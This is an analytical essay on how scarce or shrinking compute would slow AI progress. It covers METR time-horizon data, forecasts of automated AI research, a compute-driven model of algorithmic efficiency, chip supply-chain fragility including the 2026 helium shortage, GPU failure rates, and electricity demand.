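AI does much worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented new METR results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

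Part of the reason is how developers train these models. In *reinforcement learning*, they reward a model for successful attempts. This has worked well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

Ordinary research work falls between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time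 was therefore around three hours, well below the 12 hours that METR had measured for a model released eight months earlier. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. He is probably right about AI's current ability, but progress is still fast, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

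### Forecasts from 2027 to mid-century

The shortest forecasts are for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI develops its own successors. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd considers nearly full automation of that research plausible by the end of the year.

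OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It met an earlier target in September 2026 with an "intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch gives Google DeepMind a roughly 30% chance of reporting by late 2027 that its models have crossed one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research.

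Other people expect to wait decades. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. "Every job" is a stricter standard than advanced AI, because it includes physical work. The researchers also answered before most of the progress in the table above. People who still expect a long wait usually argue that real work is messier than tests, and that experiments need compute and data that better software can't replace.

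Even 2047 is about nine years before Hanson and Fernández-Villaverde expect world population to peak. For population decline to prevent advanced AI, the decline would have to start earlier than they expect, or AI would have to take much longer than the survey suggests. A shortage of compute could come sooner, because the world could stop adding chips at the present rate while its population and economy were still growing.

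### Why AI slows down when compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to calculate how much such a shortage would matter. In its model, the time horizon depends on *effective compute*, the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, efficiency doubles.

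Researchers mostly find better methods by running experiments, and these need compute too. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with the equation that Jones uses for ideas, but with experimental compute in place of people:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *E* is experimental compute and *A* is efficiency. As before, *λ* measures how much extra input helps, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute grows as well. After a short adjustment,

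growth of efficiency = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experimental compute

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this implies that a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, *γ*. If companies also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

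Since *γ*, *λ* and *β* don't change, halving the exponential growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Compute would grow about twofold a year instead of fourfold, and time horizons would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. When compute grows more slowly, companies train smaller models than they otherwise would and also learn less about how to train them.

Whitfill and colleagues put *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. With these values and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, close to the seven months that METR measured. This agreement is encouraging, although each number is uncertain.

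The weakest assumption is that only compute limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The number of researchers kept growing in that calculation, but in a general decline it would probably fall along with compute, which would bring the reduction back towards 50% or push it higher.

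### A check on Llama and Qwen models

Under the model, each tenfold increase in compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor if the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of very different sizes trained in nearly the same way.

The time horizons were mostly inferred from scores on other tests, which gave 30 data points covering about a 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. Allowing for how efficiently developers had matched training data to model size raised this to 95%. Meta, for example, had used the same data for every size of Llama. On the estimated slope, ten times the compute makes the time horizon nearly three times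 as long.

The fit is good, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, because they had only two model families and the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. If that shortfall is real, each tenfold increase in compute yields less improvement than the one before, and a slowdown would cause longer delays than their main forecast suggests.

### How long would the delays be?

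Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at about the usual rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. The researchers assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at the rate seen since 2018.

If the earlier trend had continued, AI would have reached 50% success on one-month tasks by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. Reaching 80% success on one-month tasks would be delayed by seven years. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, AI would reach even 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast.

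A slowdown delays harder milestones longer because more of the progress they need comes after it begins. Suppose time horizons double every seven months for three years and every fourteen months after that. A milestone that needs five doublings arrives on time, after 35 months. One that needs eight is twenty months late, and one that needs twelve is four years late. Advanced AI is a harder milestone than one-month software tasks, so if this model is right, such a slowdown should delay it by more than four years.

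A slowdown in the growth of compute is also much milder than a decline. In OpenAI's projection, compute never shrinks and chips keep getting cheaper, but a struggling chip industry might not be able to keep lowering prices.

### What has happened since the forecast

AI has progressed faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. When METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons with more long tasks, the doubling time was still about 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days since 2023. A month of work is about 167 hours, or fourteen times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one, compared with 2029 on the original trend.

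*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such extrapolations. Its analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4. Beyond half an hour, difficulty seems to rise steadily with the logarithm of task length.

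The strongest evidence against the compute model, in which progress is always proportional to the growth of compute, comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

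METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that one impressive new model, Claude Mythos, might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's estimate makes that a less likely explanation of the whole trend.

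Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the cuts as necessary to avoid giving others "a road map" for going faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

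The finding is important, but it concerns only training compute. Anthropic also needs many chips to run the AI that helps its researchers. Progress may therefore depend less than before on larger training runs, but at least as much on chips.

### Some algorithms pay off only at large scale

Whitfill and colleagues use a single number for efficiency in both large and small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption is badly wrong for some of the most important inventions.

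An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of these gains by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at several sizes. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023, they estimated that the first transformers would be about 350 times more efficient than LSTMs. A better rule for balancing model size against training data also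 helped more at large scale.

These two changes made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The percentage depends on extending results from tiny models to ones that used about a million times more compute. They also left out recent methods such as reinforcement learning. But even if the true share is much lower, part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms comes from using more compute.

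A declining society would lose little of the benefit of the AI methods it already had. If compute fell by 3% a year, it would take 77 years to fall tenfold, and the transformer would keep most of its advantage. Finding a comparable new architecture would be harder. If its advantage is small in modest experiments and large only in training runs bigger than any so far, researchers who can run only modest experiments may test it and discard it.

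### What if compute shrinks?

Whitfill and colleagues studied slower growth in compute, but their equation for algorithms can also be used for an actual decline. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from their estimate that efficiency currently grows 3.5-fold a year, and assumes that experimental compute falls by 3% a year from now on. The total gain in efficiency over all future time is then

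(1 + *β* × ln 3.5 / (*λ* × 0.03))^(1/*β*)

The total gain is about 43-fold if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly (*β* and *λ* both equal to 1), and about 5-fold if it rises quickly (*β* equal to 3).

| Years from now | Experimental compute left | Efficiency, *β* = 1 | Efficiency, *β* = 3 | Efficiency with constant compute, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 12 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 20 | 55% | 20 | 3.9 | 26 |
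| 50 | 22% | 33 | 4.6 | 64 |
| 100 | 5% | 41 | 4.9 | 126 |
| Eventually | 0% | 43 | 5.0 | No ceiling |

The first of these cases is more realistic, because if *β* were three times *λ*, experimental compute would have had to grow about 43-fold a year to keep efficiency growing 3.5-fold, far faster than it actually grew. The starting rate is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, which would put the first total between 23 and 121.

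A 43-fold gain is only three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the present rate. Hanson's formula gives a similar answer: if compute has been doubling every six months and then starts to halve every 23 years, about 2.7 years' worth of further progress remains. For the economy as a whole, his formula left several decades' worth after growth turned to decline, because the economy doubles only every 24 years or so, while AI has depended on an input that grows about fifty times faster.

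The last column shows that most of the loss to AI research in the first decade comes from compute no longer growing. After ten years, efficiency is 12 times today's level if compute slowly shrinks and 14 times if it stays constant, compared with more than 250,000 times on the present trend.

Training runs would shrink too. If they also shrank by 3% a year, effective compute would peak after about 22 years at 11 times today's level, which would roughly triple the time horizon, for example from 12 hours to 36. If new ideas quickly became harder to find, the horizon would reach only about 18 hours. People could keep using the best model they had trained, but on these assumptions they would never build one that completed month-long tasks half the time.

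The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make the outlook worse. If only 12% of current efficiency growth would continue without larger scale, total gains fall from 43-fold to 6-fold in one case and from 5-fold to about 2.5-fold in the other. These figures are rough because the 12% share comes from 2012 to 2023 and may not apply to newer methods.

All this assumes that the decline starts now. Even with OpenAI's slower growth in compute, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033. A decline that began in the 2050s would come too late to prevent that, and could affect only what had not yet been achieved.

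### Could AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

The main objection to these calculations is that they leave out AI that does research on AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions rule out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

The version of their model with human researchers shows roughly how much this matters. They cite an estimate that researchers' work accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress at OpenAI and experimental compute for one-third. If compute falls by 3% a year but research work stays constant, the combined input falls by only 1% a year. If *β* is 1, the total gain then rises from 43-fold to about 126-fold. If research work grew by 1.5% a year, it would cancel the loss of compute, and the total gain would have no ceiling.

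AI can also increase the amount of research done by making itself more efficient. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and total compute still shrinks by 3% a year. If new ideas become harder to find slowly, the total gain is about 3,300-fold. If they become harder to find quickly, it is about 7-fold, compared with 5-fold without this effect. AI researchers could make an enormous difference or hardly any, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

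METR's report is the best evidence that coding agents are already making a difference. METR saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would be significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times. OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. Compute declining by 3% a year would take about twelve years to fall that far, so today's agents could offset those years of decline if the researchers are right about what the agents are worth to them.

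Agents' results in more direct tests have been less impressive. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents worked on questions that researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

METR also tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models improved speed by about 1% and 1.5% with up to $10,000 per attempt, and that people were better value for any budget above $3,300. The contest had been running for almost two years, so the easy improvements were gone. That makes it a fair test for a mature field, though newer models might do better.

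Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. But AI can help a great deal without a runaway process, and in a slow decline AI research would only need to offset a loss of a few per cent a year.

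The harder problem is that AI that does research needs chips too. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. A human expert costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that METR assumes. List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, but a company that replaces people with AI still becomes more dependent on compute. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. AI therefore helps more with the shortage of researchers that Hanson fears than with a shortage of chips.

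The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI also comes from companies whose compute is still growing. Agents that suggest twice as many experiments are very useful when there are spare chips to run them. With fewer chips each year, researchers would need agents that choose better experiments, and METR found AI weakest at that kind of judgement.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

Chinese laboratories are the closest present-day test of how scarcer computing affects AI progress, because American export controls restrict their purchases of the best chips. Even so, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones.

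The controls had a large gap, because Chinese companies could not import the chips but could use them in data centres abroad. Their success so far therefore can't show how they would do without those chips, so it is less encouraging for a society with scarce compute than it looks.

Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. If Chinese companies lost the use of foreign data centres, that would test this claim, because they would keep their researchers and knowledge and lose only access to chips.

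The compute model will look too pessimistic if Chinese laboratories stay a few months behind without foreign chips. If they fall further behind each year, the model will look about right, as will Gundlach and colleagues' claim that companies with the most compute gain most from new algorithms.

Even a good result for China would be weak evidence about the effects of a worldwide decline. A laboratory that is a few months behind can read what the leaders publish and train its models on the output of the leaders' models, a method called distillation, so it doesn't have to run most of the experiments that failed. If compute became scarce everywhere, the leading laboratories would still have to run those experiments, and everyone else would have less to copy.

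## Could a shrinking industrial base still supply the chips and power AI needs?

The calculations about scarce compute were based on compute shrinking by a few per cent a year, in step with the rest of industry. Chip production could fall much faster, because a handful of companies make almost all AI chips and depend on suppliers that are hard to replace. But the chips already in use would keep working for years, and AI takes up a small enough share of world output that a much poorer society could afford it if it wanted to.

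### How companies make AI chips

A chip factory, or *fab*, starts with a disc of very pure silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto it with light, and other machines etch the patterns and add thin layers of material. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). According to MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that use it. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

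Epoch AI, a research group, lists three main components of an AI chip: logic dies that do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply them with data, and advanced packaging that joins the two. The data centres that house the chips use roughly twice as much electricity as the chips alone, because of power supplies, networks and cooling, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

| Step | Who does it |
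|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML |
| Most advanced logic | TSMC in Taiwan (about 90%), Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC |
| Helium, used for cooling | United States (43%), Qatar (33%) in 2025 |

A chain like this can break even if every part is quite reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve steps each depend on one irreplaceable company, and that each company has a 1% chance every year of closing for good. The chance that all twelve still exist after twenty years is only 9%. In practice, other companies would try to take over a missing step, so the chain's survival depends largely on how quickly they could do it.

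### Why the newest chips need a world market

Gwern Branwen concluded in *Slowing Moore's Law* that governments could slow progress in computing by controlling chip factories, because so few factories matter. Relying on so few factories also makes chip production vulnerable to an unplanned industrial decline.

A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Around 2015, TSMC was planning one for $26 billion, roughly the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Branwen thought a fab might cost $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. That looks too high for now, since the essay's figure for a TSMC plant due in 2028 is about $32 billion. But rising costs have already driven most manufacturers out of advanced chipmaking. Twenty companies could make chips with 130-nanometre technology, five could do so at 20 to 22 nanometres, and MacroPolo counts only two that make them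 at scale at 5 nanometres and below.

These costs are mostly fixed, so a fab needs a great many customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research, machines and buildings for the newest chips cost $60 billion a year regardless of output, while materials and labour add $40 billion at today's volume.

| Sales volume | Price that covers the costs (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 115 |
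| 50% | 160 |
| 20% | 340 |
| 10% | 640 |

A small fall in income could therefore do disproportionate damage to chipmakers. People who feel slightly poorer can keep an old phone for two more years, so phone sales might fall by a third when incomes have fallen by a tenth. Chip prices then have to rise, which puts off more customers. The newest fabs could close while the rest of the economy was still largely intact.

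AI companies rely on buyers of other products, such as phones and computers, to help pay for chip fabs. The four largest designers of AI chips bought over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Most of the remaining logic goes into those other products.

AI might be able to support the fabs by itself. On the invented cost figures, the price of logic would have to rise more than fivefold if volume fell to 12%. Epoch AI estimates that all the components of the four designers' chips, including the logic, cost about $53 billion in 2025. If all of them became five times as expensive, the total would be about a quarter of 1% of world output, which is a lot for a few companies but affordable for the world. Losing the world market is therefore a serious threat to cheap chips, but a smaller one to chips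 that governments or AI companies badly want.

A society that lost the newest fabs could also fall back on older ones. ASML's EUV machines are necessary only for chips below 7 nanometres. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, with 7-nanometre technology, and the older V100 with 12-nanometre technology. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In theory, about 52,000 A100s or 130,000 V100s could do the same calculations in the same time. They would need more electricity and a more complicated network, but a model like that could be trained with much less advanced chipmaking than today's best chips require.

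### Ageing populations and broken trade

In *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022), the geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan expects ageing populations to leave too few workers and consumers, and the United States to stop protecting world shipping. Trade would then break up into regions, and products that depend on parts from many countries would be among the first to disappear. If he is right and advanced AI does not arrive before the break-up, it may have to wait until a region rebuilds the whole supply chain.

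Taiwan and South Korea have some of the lowest birth rates in the world, but chip factories don't need many people. Labour made up less than 10% of costs in the more modern American factories of the early 2000s, according to research that Branwen quotes. TSMC had over 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. If they stay for forty years on average, the company has to replace about 2,000 a year, which is 1.5% of the roughly 135,000 babies born in Taiwan in 2024. Its suppliers need engineers too, and the best engineers will be harder to find. But chip companies pay well and could keep hiring long after restaurants and schools had run short of staff.

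A breakdown in trade is more dangerous because it could happen within a few years. A Taiwanese fab without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and imported fuel would stop even if Taiwan had plenty of engineers. Regions would try to replace what they lost, and Zeihan himself expects a lot of chip investment in the American Midwest, far from any likely war. But rebuilding the whole supply chain within one region would take years, and each region would have fewer customers to share the fixed costs.

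### What the blockade of Hormuz did to chip supply

The world had a partial test of broken trade in 2026, when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and stopped most of Qatar's helium exports. Qatar had produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025 (63 million of 190 million cubic metres). Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and machines, carry reactive chemicals and find leaks in vacuum chambers. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* says none of these uses has a workable substitute.

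Taiwan was especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). It also buys about a third of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar, according to QFC's *Helium under pressure*, so the same blockade threatened the fuel for its power stations.

Early forecasts of the helium shortage's effects were alarming. Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were weeks away from being affected. The analytics company GlobalData, quoted in IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026), considered helium a larger immediate threat to chips and AI than oil, and warned of delays to data centres in the Gulf. Helium spot prices more than doubled. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* describes a letter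 in which the American supplier Airgas told a customer to expect at most half its usual supply.

But the chip factories kept running. Customs data show that the United States became the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). Five months after the war began, chipmakers in all three had avoided broad disruptions to production (Wang, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, 2026). Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled (Epoch AI, *AI chips*). A serious helium shortage at the factories should have been visible in those figures.

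Small (2026), in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*, predicted that chipmakers would outbid everyone else for helium because it is a small part of the cost of a very valuable product. Hospitals with MRI scanners and university laboratories are less able to pay higher prices. A shortage that stopped medical research before chip production would favour AI over several of the other technologies in question.

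The test was also fairly easy, because one helium supplier failed while the largest could still export and world industry was otherwise healthy. Chipmakers now depend on the United States instead of Qatar, and the United States sold the last of its federal helium system in 2024. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes an American official who calls the gas a possible "single point of failure". In a general decline, several such shortages could happen at once, with no healthy supplier to turn to.

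Branwen's examples show that small accidents can have lasting effects even in good times. In 1993 a fire at one Japanese factory stopped more than half of the world's production of a resin used in chip packages. Spot prices for memory more than doubled within four weeks, although manufacturers found plenty of alternatives to the resin within days. Floods in Thailand in 2011 hit a quarter of the world's hard-drive production, and the cost per gigabyte at Backblaze, a storage company, took two years to return to its earlier level. Hard-drive makers were also merging at the time, so the floods probably weren't the only reason prices stayed high.

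The memory shortage of 2026 arose instead because AI companies ordered so much memory that not enough was left for everyone else. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects phone and computer shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026. Data centres have had trouble too, since Western Digital had sold all the hard drives it could make that year. But AI buyers have mostly obtained their memory by leaving less for people who wanted a cheap phone. That supports the view that AI could keep its share of a shrinking supply, though each unsold phone also slightly reduces the income that pays for the fabs.

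### What if the factories stopped?

If every chip factory closed tomorrow, existing AI chips would probably last more than three years. Google has reported eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in early 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of only one to three years, citing an unnamed Google engineer. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post. It probably came from a paid interview, in which experts have good reason to sound certain.

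Companies often replace chips that still work. In Epoch AI's data, they used recent designs to train leading models for a median of 3.9 years after release, then switched to better ones. If nobody were making new chips, companies would retire old ones only when they failed.

The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips, the kind most AI companies use. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined chip use. In a cleaned version of the data, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 failures of the two main kinds, or roughly 4% a year. In these failures, a chip either lost contact with its computer or had a memory error it could not correct. Heat made a large difference. Goedecke notes that in the best-cooled racks, more than 90% of the chips in the coolest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60%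 in the hottest.

Modern AI chips run hotter than older ones. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3.1. SpaceDaily puts the resulting annual failure rate at 9%, which may overstate permanent losses because a restart can fix many faults.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), who built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 chips and ran it for a year. Only one V100 failed, although five ordinary processors and two network cards also had to be removed. Another 50 incidents needed only a reset. However, the researchers had tested the V100s first and discarded weak ones. The true failure rate could also easily be several times higher, because a single failure is too few to estimate it precisely.

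The table applies these rates to the present stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that this stock was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, which suggests roughly 35 million by December. The last row assumes that failures become much more common with age. That row is a guess, because nobody has run large numbers of AI chips for twenty years.

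| Yearly failure rate | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | H100 equivalents after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (second-hand V100s) | 95% | 90% | 82% | 29 million |
| 4% (Titan) | 82% | 66% | 44% | 15 million |
| 9% (Meta) | 62% | 39% | 15% | 5 million |
| 9%, then 20% after year 5 | 62% | 20% | 2% | 0.8 million |

Even in the last row, the surviving chips would have almost fifty times the computing power that Meta used for its Llama model. The 5 million in the row above would probably exceed the largest data centre of 2026, since Epoch AI put the record at about 300,000 in mid-2025, doubling every seven months. A society with no working fab could therefore still train large models two decades later, if it could gather enough of the chips and repair the machines around them.

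This is probably optimistic about repairs. Titan's operators had to rework its hardware three times, but they could order new parts. Without factories, engineers would have to take parts from broken servers. Large training runs also need spare machines to replace failed ones. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) estimates that a very large system needs 5 to 20% more machines than it uses.

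If chip production stopped, AI wouldn't disappear, but it would lose the growth in compute that has driven most of its progress. Algorithmic efficiency would improve about 14-fold in total if compute fell by 9% a year, compared with 43-fold on the same assumptions if it fell by 3% a year. The existing stock of chips could keep useful AI running for decades. Whether it could also produce advanced AI would depend on how close researchers were when the factories closed.

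### Would there be enough electricity?

AI uses a lot of electricity for a single industry, but only a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated that the January stock of AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts. Its *AI data centers* puts AI's use by July at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, so if AI uses 35 gigawatts, its share is 1%. If world generation fell by half, all of AI's present chips could still run on 2% of what remained.

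AI would still have to compete for electricity with heating, hospitals and factories, and a government might cut power to data centres first. But a society short of power could train AI wherever electricity is cheap, such as near a remote hydroelectric dam, because training doesn't have to respond to users immediately.

Relying on older chips would increase the demand for electricity. Cao and colleagues found that their V100s produced about four times as much carbon per word-piece of output as Nvidia's newest chips when running a small model, mainly because they used more electricity, and about forty times as much when running a larger one. A society that could make only V100-class chips would need perhaps 80 megawatts to repeat Meta's training run with 130,000 of them, assuming 300 watts for each chip and as much again for everything else. One small power station could supply that, but running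 the finished model for hundreds of millions of people would be much harder.

Chip factories are less flexible than data centres, and a steady power supply matters more to them than a large one. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dropped for about 0.07 seconds. Branwen reports that the plant took two days to recover fully and that the dip cut world production of that type of memory by 7.5% for the quarter. In 2019 a 13-minute outage at another fab reduced a quarter's world output by about 16%. On an unreliable grid, accidents like these could happen every month.

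A fab could protect itself from a failing grid with its own power station. Branwen estimates that a large enough one would cost at most $420 million, a small fraction of the tens of billions the fab is worth. Chipmakers could therefore survive better than most industries, as long as they could still buy fuel and spare parts for the power station.

### A poor country can build a bomb

The main argument against the pessimists is that a society doesn't have to cut everything equally. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That is about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $125 trillion. The total includes spending on things like warehouses, but it leaves out many other companies, including all the Chinese ones.

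If world output halved and spending on AI stayed the same, AI's share of output would rise to 1.2%. If everything AI companies buy also became 60% more expensive, as chips did at half volume in the earlier example, buying the same amount would take 1.9% of output. The world spends a larger share than that on its armed forces, so a society that thought AI important enough could afford it even after losing half its income.

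Governments have made choices like this before. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after a war that killed more than 20 million of its people and two years after a famine. North Korea had a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and by 2017 had missiles that could probably reach the United States. Both governments took what their weapons programmes needed from people who had very little. Greer's view that poverty ends expensive research is wrong when a government is frightened enough.

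But nuclear weapons are easier to build through this kind of effort than chips are. A weapons programme succeeds once it has made a few dozen working devices, at almost any price, and they can stay useful for decades. Spies also gave Stalin's scientists details of the American design, which they copied for their first test. A training run needs tens of thousands of nearly identical chips, each with billions of working parts, and the factory must constantly control nearly every step.

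The Soviet Union also tried to make chips, with much worse results. Chris Miller describes in *Chip War* (2022) how the government built a city for microelectronics outside Moscow, stole Western designs and told its engineers to copy them. The engineers succeeded, but a copied chip was out of date by the time they could produce it, and Soviet factories could not match Western quality or volume. North Korea has achieved even less. When Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of a North Korean missile in Ukraine in 2024, it found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters from American companies.

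The Soviet case is a little less discouraging than it looks. Soviet engineers fell behind because the leading chipmakers kept improving. In a declining world nobody would be making such rapid progress, and it might be enough to keep making the chips of 2020. The government would also start with working factories and experienced staff, whereas the Soviet Union had to build most of its industry from nothing.

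China is a better guide, because its government badly wants chips and has limited access to foreign machines. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot get beyond 7-nanometre technology, according to MacroPolo. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre. That is still several times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. So a country with about a sixth of world output can, without EUV machines, make chips good enough to train large models. But China used a great deal of older foreign equipment, and its industrial base was growing.

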